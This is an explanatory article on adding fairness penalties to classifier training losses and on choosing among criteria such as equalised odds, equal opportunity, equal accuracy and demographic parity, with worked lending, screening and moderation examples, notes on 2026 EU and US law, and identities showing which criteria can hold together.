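# Fairness penalties in the training loss, and the choice among equalised odds, equal accuracy and related criteria

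## Group fairness criteria and why training cannot use them directly

A fairness penalty is a term added to a classifier's training loss that raises the loss when the model treats groups unequally. Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide about people, and a model that fits past records well can still treat men and women, or members of different races, very differently. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data does not fix this. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment on census records in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, a gap of 19 percentage points. A simple model trained on those records widened the gap in its predictions to about 34 points. When sex was removed from the training data, the gap was still 28 points, because other features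 are correlated with sex.

### Scores, thresholds and training

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Most such models first compute a score between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimate of the probability that the case is positive (here, that the applicant will repay). A threshold then turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.41 does not.

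Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number a dozen or many millions, until the scores fit a set of cases whose true labels are known. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For a case with score $p$ and true label $y$ (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative) it is

$$-\,[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,].$$

The loss is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label.

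Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Where a function is flat, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to move in.

### One classifier and two groups

A confusion table sorts the cases a model has decided into four cells: true positives (positives accepted), false negatives (positives rejected), false positives (negatives accepted) and true negatives (negatives rejected). A positive can be a bad outcome; for example, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) count an arrest as a positive because the risk assessment is meant to predict arrests.

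In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) use invented counts to show how much can differ between two groups even when their error rates are the same. Their classifier detects which demographic groups a social media post is about. In the example, 100 of 200 posts concern group A and 20 concern group B. The criteria are easier to picture for a lender with 200 applicants from each group, of whom 100 in group A and 20 in group B would repay, and the arithmetic is the same.

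| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (actual positives) | 100 | 20 |
| Would default (actual negatives) | 100 | 180 |
| True positives | 80 | 16 |
| False negatives | 20 | 4 |
| False positives | 30 | 54 |
| True negatives | 70 | 126 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 0.50 in group A and 0.10 in group B. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of actual positives that the lender accepts, is 0.80 in both groups (80/100 in A and 16/20 in B). The false positive rate (FPR), the share of actual negatives that the lender accepts, is 0.30 in both (30/100 in A and 54/180 in B). The true negative rate (TNR), the share of actual negatives that the lender rejects, is therefore 0.70 in both.

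### The criteria

A group fairness criterion picks one or more statistics from the confusion table and requires them to be the same in every group. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the decision and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity, for instance, is the equation

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

The other criteria have the same form, but each uses a different probability. The table gives each criterion's probability for a group $g$ and its value for each of the lender's two groups.

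| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g)$ and $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$ | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$ | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Equal accuracy | $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g)$ | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=g)$ | 0.73 | 0.23 |

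The classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly, and equal opportunity with it, and fails the other three.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the decision to be independent of the group given the true label. For yes-or-no decisions, this means every group has the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal TPRs. In lending, for example, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the criterion sets no requirement for people who would default.

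Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, compares selection rates, the share of each group that receives a positive decision. The lender accepts 110 of 200 applicants in group A (55%) and 70 of 200 in group B (35%). The criterion does not use true labels, so a perfect classifier violates it whenever base rates differ. In this example, a perfect classifier would accept half of group A and a tenth of group B, the shares that would repay.

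Gupta and colleagues call equal accuracy "accuracy parity", and Berk and colleagues call it "overall accuracy equality". Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, require equal overall misclassification rates, which is the same condition because the misclassification rate is one minus the accuracy. The lender classifies 150 applicants correctly in group A (80 + 70) and 142 in group B (16 + 126). Berk and colleagues report that the criterion is not commonly used, because it does not separate accuracy on positives from accuracy on negatives.

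It is easy to mistake equalised odds for equal accuracy, and the original paper invites the mistake. Hardt and colleagues wrote that equalised odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". That holds for positives and negatives taken separately, but it does not hold for overall accuracy, as the lender's figures show. If $\pi$ is a group's base rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{TNR}.$$

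Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75 in group A and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.71 in group B. The groups have the same TPR and TNR, but their accuracies differ because their base rates differ. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of TPR and TNR, does not depend on the base rate and is 0.75 in both groups. Some papers that set out to equalise accuracy report balanced accuracy instead, so it matters which of the two a result refers to.

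Predictive parity requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of positive decisions is correct in each group. The lender fails this criterion because 80 of the 110 loans in group A go to people who repay, compared with only 16 of the 70 in group B. False omission parity applies the same test to rejections, comparing the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, which is 20 of 90 in group A and 4 of 130 in group B. Berk and colleagues also define treatment equality, an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. The lender fails that too, with ratios of 0.67 in group A and 0.07 in group B. Equal calibration extends predictive parity to scores, requiring that among people with the same score, the share of actual positives is the same in every group.

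These statistics are all fractions, and it matters for training whether the denominator depends on the model's predictions. The denominator of the TPR is the number of actual positives, which is fixed by the data, while the denominator of precision is the number of acceptances, which changes with the model. In *FAIRRET*, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) call a statistic linear if its denominator does not depend on the predictions, and treat the others, which are strictly linear-fractional, as harder. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy use linear statistics, while predictive parity, false omission parity and treatment equality use strictly linear-fractional ones.

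Exact equality is rare, so developers need to measure the size of a violation. The teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* gives two common choices, the largest difference between any two groups and the smallest ratio. For the lender's selection rates, the difference is 0.20 and the ratio is 0.64. The ratio falls short of the 80% rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports and *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) uses to measure disparate impact. For equalised odds, developers can use the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, both of which are zero here.

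### Adding the disparity to the loss

The general recipe is to choose parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ is a measure of disparity and $\lambda$, the penalty weight, sets how much the disparity counts. Gupta and colleagues begin from a version in which $L$ is the average of the groups' error rates and $D$ adds up each group's distance from that average. The lender's error rates are 0.25 and 0.29, so $L$ is 0.27, $D$ is 0.04 and the total is 0.27 + 0.04λ.

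Suppose the only alternative is a model with an error rate of 0.29 in both groups. Its total is 0.29 at any penalty weight, so it has the lower total of the two models once λ exceeds 0.5. Yet it gives group A worse decisions and group B no better ones. The formula does not rule out this outcome, which is called levelling down.

In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues added an early fairness penalty to the loss of a logistic regression, a simple model that passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. The penalty increases with the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues instead adjusted the model after training. Zafar and colleagues, in *Fairness Constraints*, limited the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary during training, and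 this limit can be rewritten as a penalty. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) reports that the AIF360 toolkit's implementation of the 2012 method supports only logistic regression, and *MIFair* (2026) generalises the method to a wider set of fairness definitions.

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data, for instance by altering labels or by mapping the features to a form that no longer depends on the sensitive attribute. Zafar and colleagues object that this treats the learning algorithm as a black box and can reduce accuracy unpredictably. In-processing changes the training itself, through a penalty or a hard limit on the disparity. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs but not the model, typically by giving each group its own threshold.

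### Why a counted rate has no usable gradient

The recipe fails if $D$ is one of the disparities in the table above, because each is calculated from counts of decisions. For example, suppose a small change in the parameters raises the score of an applicant in group B who would repay from 0.62 to 0.63. The cross-entropy loss for this applicant falls from 0.478 to 0.462, which gives gradient descent a direction in which to move the parameters. But the decision does not change, because both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so group B's TPR is still 16/20.

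In symbols, let $s_i$ be the score of applicant $i$ and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$\text{TPR}_B = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0.5],$$

where the sum runs over the 20 people in group B who would repay. Plotted against any one score, this is a step. It is flat up to the threshold, jumps by 0.05 and is flat again. On the flat parts the slope is zero, and at the jump there is no slope. An applicant with a score of 0.499 is a hair's breadth from approval, but the slope there is as flat as at 0.1 and gives no hint that the threshold is near.

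The parameters affect the disparity only through the scores. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial D}{\partial s_i}\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta},$$

and the first factor in every term is zero unless some score sits exactly on the threshold. The gradient of $L + \lambda D$ is then simply the gradient of $L$. A developer who set λ to 1,000 would see a much larger loss on the screen, but starting from the same parameters and data, gradient descent would take exactly the same steps as with λ at zero.

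Zafar and colleagues make the same point geometrically, observing that the decision boundary can move without changing the ratio of selection rates as long as each person stays on the same side of it. They add that the ratio is not a convex function of the parameters, which makes it hard to optimise efficiently. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, found the same obstacle with a much wider family of goals, including minimum recall and limits on how many decisions may change when a new model replaces an old one. All of these goals are built from the same yes-or-no indicators.

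Accuracy is also a count, so ordinary training minimises cross-entropy instead. A fairness term likewise needs a surrogate, a differentiable function that stands in for the count. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) lists two replacements for the step function, a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped curve) and a hinge (flat up to a point, then rising in a straight line). Gradient descent can follow the slope of either, but both differ from the original function, and Cotter and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a replacement may overshoot the original requirement or fail to meet it.

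## Choosing a criterion from the purpose and the cost of errors

A surrogate replaces one particular count, so developers have to choose a criterion before they write the surrogate's formula. The choice depends mainly on how a wrong decision affects the people it concerns and on how reliable the recorded labels are. The table lists common situations and the criteria that fit them.

| Question | Answer | Criterion it favours |
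|---|---|---|
| Which error harms the people concerned? | Missing a positive | Equal opportunity |
| | Wrongly flagging a negative | Equal FPR |
| | Both, in different ways | Equalised odds |
| | Both, to the same degree | Equal accuracy |
| Are the labels reliable? | No, and less so for one group | Demographic parity, or better labels |
| Does the decision allot a scarce good? | Yes, to people who need it | Equal opportunity, with need as the positive label |
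| | Yes, and everyone has an equal claim | Demographic parity |
| Must a positive decision be right equally often in every group? | Yes | Predictive parity |
| Will someone act on the score itself? | Yes | Equal calibration |

### Who bears each error

An error often affects the decision-maker and the person concerned differently. A lender that turns down a good applicant loses some interest, while the applicant may be unable to buy a house. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a framework for comparing groups by the benefit or harm that decisions bring to the people they affect. The most popular group criteria are special cases of this framework, and writing a criterion in its terms makes the criterion's assumptions explicit. For example, equal opportunity in lending assumes that a loan is a benefit and that only people who would repay have a claim to it.

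*Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, bases its advice on whether the decision helps or punishes people. When a positive decision brings extra help, the model harms the people it misses, so the auditor should compare false negative rates and false omission rates. The false negative rate is one minus the TPR, so equal false negative rates amount to equal opportunity. When a positive decision brings a punishment, the model harms the people it wrongly flags, so the auditor should compare FPRs and false discovery rates (the share of positive decisions that are wrong). *Aequitas* treats COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used in pretrial release decisions, as punitive. Grazioso et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, also choose equal FPRs for criminal risk. In their example, among people who would not reoffend,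 a model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 30% of the other.

These rules depend on which outcome the developer calls positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates software that warns universities about struggling students, where the positive decision is "predicted successful". A false positive is a struggling student whom the advisers never see, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advising slot. Under that convention, equal opportunity protects students who would succeed anyway. A developer who wants struggling students in every group to have the same chance of help needs equal false positive rates instead.

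Advising slots are scarce, so a model that wastes more of them also misses more students in need. If 80 students need help and the advisers can see 50, every slot given to a student who does not need it leaves one more student in need without help. In general, with $k$ slots, $n$ people in need and $t$ slots that reach them, the model wastes $k-t$ slots and misses $n-t$ people. Both numbers fall as $t$ rises, so the developer cannot trade one error for the other overall, but must still decide how the groups share the slots. Equal opportunity, with need as the positive label, gives people in need the same chance of a slot in every group. Demographic parity divides the slots in proportion to group size, which makes sense for something like a lottery for school places but less sense for medical help.

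Some models output a score, and a person makes the decision. A doctor who reads a risk of 30% needs to know that it means 30% for both women and men, which is the argument for equal calibration. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) warns that under equalised odds, scores will not be calibrated across groups if base rates differ, so a developer usually has to give up one of the two.

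### When the labels are unreliable

Equalised odds, equal opportunity and equal accuracy all compare decisions with recorded labels, so they inherit any bias in the records. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, 100 of whom have a disease. The records list all 100 in group A but only 60 in group B, because doctors missed the other 40. The table compares two models that both find all 100 sick people in group A. In group B, one finds only the 60 recorded cases and the other finds all 100.

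| | Group A, either model | Group B, model that copies the records | Group B, model that finds all the sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| TPR against the records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FPR against the records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy against the records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Actual TPR | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The model that copies the records satisfies equalised odds, equal accuracy and equal opportunity when the records are used as labels, although it misses 40 sick people in group B. Measured against the same labels, the better model fully satisfies equal opportunity but appears to violate the other two criteria, and a penalty for either would push it towards missing those 40 people. Demographic parity uses no labels. It favours the better model here, which flags 10% of each group, but only because the disease is equally common in both groups.

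*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured this kind of damage by changing positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, varying the proportion changed from none to all. Wrong labels affected the model's fairness considerably more than a shortage of data from that group did, and the main change was in the group's true positive rate. Changing only a fifth of the positive labels could have a sizeable effect.

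*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fairness penalties help in this situation. A segmentation model decides whether each pixel belongs to an object, so TPRs and FPRs can be computed over pixels as they are over loan applicants. The label is a mask that marks the object's pixels. In a set of 30,000 face images, the researchers shrank the masks for a chosen share of the women and left the men's masks unchanged. One penalty was the gap in TPR plus the gap in FPR, both computed from predicted probabilities with the shrunken masks treated as correct. Another, for demographic parity, was the gap in average predicted probability, which doesn't depend on the masks. The researchers ran a similar test on photographs of skin lesions, for which several annotators had drawn masks, and gave half of the images of darker skin looser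 masks.

The table gives the results with half of the affected group's masks altered. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and reference masks share, divided by the total area they cover together. The reference masks do not contain the added bias. The gap is the difference in IoU between the groups, in percentage points.

| Training method | Faces: mean IoU | Faces: gap | Skin lesions: mean IoU | Skin lesions: gap |
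|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.1% | 5.5 | 81.7% | 19.6 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 93.0% | 5.7 | 79.8% | 13.9 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0% | 5.6 | 79.6% | 13.6 |
| Both penalties | 92.8% | 5.8 | 79.9% | 13.1 |
| Group-conditioned model | 96.8% | 0.5 | 85.8% | 6.7 |

The penalties had almost no effect on faces. When the researchers shrank all the women's masks, the gap in Dice, another measure of overlap, was 12.19 points without a penalty and between 12.12 and 12.17 with one. The demographic parity penalty did no better than the others even though it used no labels, because the ordinary loss was still training the model on the shrunken masks. On skin lesions, the penalties closed about a third of the gap and lowered mean IoU by about two points. This result is less certain, since the lesion images have no single correct mask and a large disparity existed before the researchers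 added any bias. The method that worked best learns each group's style of annotation separately and then draws every mask in the style of a reference group. It requires someone to know or correctly guess which group has the cleaner labels.

Parikh and colleagues also show how far biased labels can mislead an audit. When the share of shrunken masks rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against those masks fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Conditioning on the reference group cut the true gap to 0.5 points, but the measured gap grew slightly, from 11.5 to 12.0, so a developer with only the biased masks would have rejected the fairer model.

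### The case for and against demographic parity

Demographic parity is easy for regulators to audit and needs no observed outcomes, as *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* points out. A company can therefore apply it to a new product with no track record, or to decisions where past discrimination has distorted the labels. It also suits an organisation that aims to select every group at the same rate.

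The main objection to a criterion that ignores outcomes is that it doesn't distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones. An employer could satisfy it by shortlisting the best-qualified men and then choosing the same share of women at random. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) similarly objects that demographic parity can mean applying different and arbitrary rules to women and men. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that requiring equal impact can weaken firms' incentive to invest in accuracy, which can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule was meant to protect.

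A gap in selection rates can come from errors or from a difference in base rates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) works through a hiring model that shortlists 250 of 500 men and 160 of 500 women, a gap of 18 percentage points. Of these applicants, 230 men and 210 women are qualified, so a perfect model would leave a gap of 4 points. Most of the gap comes from errors, since the model shortlists 78% of qualified men but 57% of qualified women.

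*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on MEPS, a medical survey. The gap in selection rates was 0.126, but the equal opportunity gap was about 0.011 and the equalised odds gap about 0.021. If the labels are right, the model makes errors at nearly the same rates in each group, and the selection gap reflects a real difference between them. But the small error gaps would not show that the model is fair if the labels missed more positives in one group.

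### Screening for a disease

In screening, the worst error is usually to miss someone who is ill. Grazioso et al. give the example of a model with a TPR of 90% in one group and 60% in another, which misses 10% of sick people in the first group and 40% in the second. Equal opportunity addresses this disparity and is the natural choice if a positive result leads only to a cheap and harmless second test. If a positive result leads straight to a biopsy or an operation, false alarms also do serious harm, and equalised odds is the better choice.

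Checking the wrong error rate can reverse an auditor's conclusion about a model. In *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), reweighting the training data of a model that predicts patients' deaths brought its FPR close to zero across ethnicity, gender and insurance groups. But its median TPR across ethnic groups was about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods. An auditor who checked only FPRs would have approved the reweighted model even though it missed most of the patients who died.

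Equal opportunity also permits levelling down. A screening model that finds 60% of sick people in both groups satisfies it, so the developer should set a minimum TPR as well. The labels should come from a test that everyone in the study took, because using past diagnoses would repeat the error of the missing 40 patients above.

### Lending

Lending is harder, because both errors can hurt the applicant. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusing a qualified applicant may harm society more than granting a loan that ends in default. That alone would favour equal opportunity. But a default also damages the borrower's finances, so approval does not always benefit the applicant.

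The Fairness Compass, a decision tree from Ruf and Detyniecki's *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), can lead to a harmful choice of criterion. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) follows one path through the tree for loan approval and arrives at demographic parity. It then cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that demographic parity can lead lenders to offer the disadvantaged group more loans its members cannot afford, which increases defaults and leaves the group poorer. Another path through the tree leads to equal false positive rates, which *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* considers the right choice for preventing this harm.

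The effect can be large, as in the example of the lender with 200 applicants in each group. The lender accepts 110 applicants in group A and 70 in group B, where only 20 would repay. If it reached demographic parity by accepting 110 in group B as well, at least 90 of those loans would default, up from 54. If it instead cut its acceptances in group A to 70, it would refuse at least 30 of the 100 people there who would repay, up from 20.

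For a lender with reliable repayment records, equalised odds is the most defensible of these criteria because it compares how often the lender refuses creditworthy applicants and approves risky ones in each group. It needs to be combined with a limit on defaults, since the lender in the example satisfies equalised odds even though most of its loans to group B end in default.

Repayment records are also incomplete, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. If it refused creditworthy people in group B in the past, no record shows that they would have repaid. The lender can test for this by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the threshold.

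None of the criteria compares how close rejected applicants came to approval. Fang and colleagues give the example of two similar applicants, one who needs $200 more income to qualify and one who needs $400 more. In mortgage data, they found that rejected women needed a larger change to qualify than rejected men, even when the model met standard parity criteria. Penalising that difference during training reduced it by more than half, with modest changes in the predictions. Lenders who expect rejected applicants to reapply have reason to measure this gap separately.

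### Detecting which groups a post is about

Gupta and colleagues argue for equal accuracy in this task because they regard its errors as symmetric. In a recommender system, content relevant to one group may be irrelevant to another, so no outcome is good for everyone. In moderation, they consider mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people as bad as the reverse. If all errors are equally bad, it makes sense to count them together and require the same error rate for every group. They object to equalised odds because it can leave a group that is the subject of fewer posts with lower accuracy, as in the example with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.71.

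Their numerical illustration supports little of this. It compares that model with one that has an accuracy of 0.77 for both groups. But the second model also makes fewer errors in total, 92 against 108, and nearly satisfies equalised odds, with TPRs of 0.77 and 0.75 and an FPR of 0.23 in both groups. The improvement could therefore come just from using a better model.

More seriously, equal accuracy allows the errors for one group to be mostly false negatives and those for another to be mostly false positives. Suppose 100 posts are about group A and 100 are about group B. A model mistakes 36 of the posts about A for posts about B, and 4 of the posts about B for posts about A.

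| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 36 | 4 |
| False positives | 4 | 36 |
| TPR | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| FPR | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every mix-up adds a false negative to one group and a false positive to the other, so the two accuracies would be equal even if most mix-ups went in one direction. Balanced accuracy is also 0.80 for both groups. The argument that both directions are equally bad may be right, but equal accuracy does not make them equally frequent. In the equal-accuracy example of Gupta and colleagues, 41 of group B's 46 errors are false positives, while group A has 23 errors of each kind.

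Whether this matters depends on how the output is used. If a moderation system applies a separate toxicity check for each group, 36% of the posts about group A never reach the right check. Gupta and colleagues accept that gaps in false negatives can be unjust in toxicity detection, and that false positives in target detection can spoil the training data for later toxicity models. Equalised odds is therefore safer for moderation. Equal accuracy is reasonable for a recommender in which a missed post and an irrelevant one are about equally annoying, provided the developer also looks at the TPRs and FPRs.

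### Published decision guides

Other guides put much the same questions in a fixed order. *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) lists the usual branching points as applicable policies, the availability of ground truth, the risk of label bias and the emphasis on each type of error. The flowchart in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) uses twelve considerations, including whether base rates are equal and whether the threshold is fixed. Following such a guide leaves a record of why a developer chose a criterion, which Ruf and Detyniecki count as one of its main benefits. The lending case suggests that developers should treat the result as provisional, because they can answer every question sensibly and still reach a criterion that harms the people it should help.

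*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that the choice must also account for the law and for what people perceive as fair. Whether the gap between groups is measured as a difference or a ratio can also affect the result. For example, selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but one group is twice as likely to be selected.

People who are not AI specialists may also want more than one criterion. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants focused on the fairness of outcomes and paired features with fairness metrics 128 times. Only six chose the same metric, or combination of metrics, for every feature they selected. A penalty that applies the same criterion to sex, age and race would not match what the other 20 wanted.

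### EU and US law in late 2026

EU law did not prescribe any of these criteria, but it restricted the data that developers could use to meet them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to look for biases in their data and correct them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, adding Article 4a on sensitive data, which includes ethnicity and health but not sex. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. A penalty that uses ethnicity in training would presumably have to pass this test. The permission extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems under strict safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI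 Omnibus final green light* (2026). The amendments also postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Until recently, a US lender's policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, even without intent, under an "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau writes in its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender that sets a different threshold for each race or sex takes a legal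 risk. Regulation B also generally bars lenders from asking for an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans, so many lenders lack the data that a fairness penalty needs. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes.

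## Checking which criteria can hold together

Developers often want to meet more than one criterion, but some combinations are impossible for any model. Whether criteria can hold together depends mainly on the groups' base rates. If the groups have the same base rate, a model can produce identical confusion tables for them, which makes every statistic equal. Conflicts arise when base rates differ, as they do for the lender (0.50 in group A and 0.10 in group B).

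### Three identities

Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds, so both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. A group with base rate $\pi$ then has

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}) = (1-\text{FPR}) + \pi\,(\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}-1).$$

Only $\pi$ differs between the groups, so subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's gives

$$\text{accuracy gap} = (\pi_A-\pi_B)(\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}-1).$$

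The selection rate is $\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, and the same subtraction gives

$$\text{selection-rate gap} = (\pi_A-\pi_B)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

Precision follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}, \qquad \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The right-hand version gives the number of correct acceptances for each incorrect one.

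The lender's figures agree with all three. The base rates differ by 0.4 and TPR + FPR − 1 is 0.1, so the accuracies should differ by 0.04, and they are 0.75 and 0.71. TPR − FPR is 0.5, so the selection rates should differ by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and they are 0.55 and 0.35. The lender makes 2.67 good loans for each bad one in group A but only 0.30 in group B, a ninefold difference that comes entirely from the base rates.

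### Demographic parity with equalised odds

When equalised odds holds and base rates differ, the selection-rate gap is zero only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The model then accepts actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the true label.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives the same condition and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would repay on time. The table shows three ways to preselect applicants, with the figure for experienced workers first.

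| | TPR | FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria met | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Equalised odds only | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.43 and 0.34 |
| Demographic parity only | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 0.26 | 0.30 and 0.30 |

A lottery that picks 30% of applicants at random could give the bank the results in the top row. Heavily penalising violations of both criteria would push a model towards that lottery. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity. The anti-discrimination framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses a different form of demographic parity.

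Equalised odds limits the selection-rate gap. TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1, so the gap is never larger than the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect classifier would have. Zhao, Coston and colleagues prove this bound in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) and also examine how equalised odds relates to equal accuracy.

### Equal accuracy with equalised odds

The accuracy gap is zero when TPR + FPR = 1, which is the same as TPR = TNR. A good classifier can meet this condition. If a model is right about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, it is right about 90% of people in any group, whatever the mix. For the lender, such a model would give these results:

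| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 18 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 10 | 18 |
| True negatives | 90 | 162 |
| TPR and FPR | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Zhao and colleagues published the accuracy identity in 2019, writing the second factor as the difference between the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR). They also tested whether training could meet both criteria on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict high income and the base rates are 31% for men and 11% for women. Two methods that aimed only at equalised odds made the differences in TPR and FPR small but left an accuracy gap of about 0.12. A third method also gave errors on positives and errors on negatives equal weight in the ordinary loss, and it brought the accuracy gap close to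 zero.

That method made more errors overall on the Adult data, where only a quarter of people have positive labels. On the COMPAS data, where nearly half do, it reduced both gaps with the smallest loss of accuracy among the fairness methods compared.

Meeting both criteria can lower accuracy. In the lender's group B, refusing everyone is right 90% of the time. A model that meets both criteria has an accuracy equal to its TPR, so it scores below 90% unless it gets at least 90% of positives and 90% of negatives right. Refusing everyone is useless to a lender, but a developer judged on accuracy will still see a drop.

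Meeting both criteria also fixes the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the TPR and the FPR together, so their sum rises from 0 to 2 and equals 1, as the criteria require, at only one point. A screening programme that aims to find 95% of sick people can therefore meet both criteria only if it also clears 95% of healthy people. If the model separates positives from negatives better in one group, that group will have a higher TPR at this point. The developer then has to improve the model for the second group or make it worse for the first.

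### The 2026 incompatibility theorems

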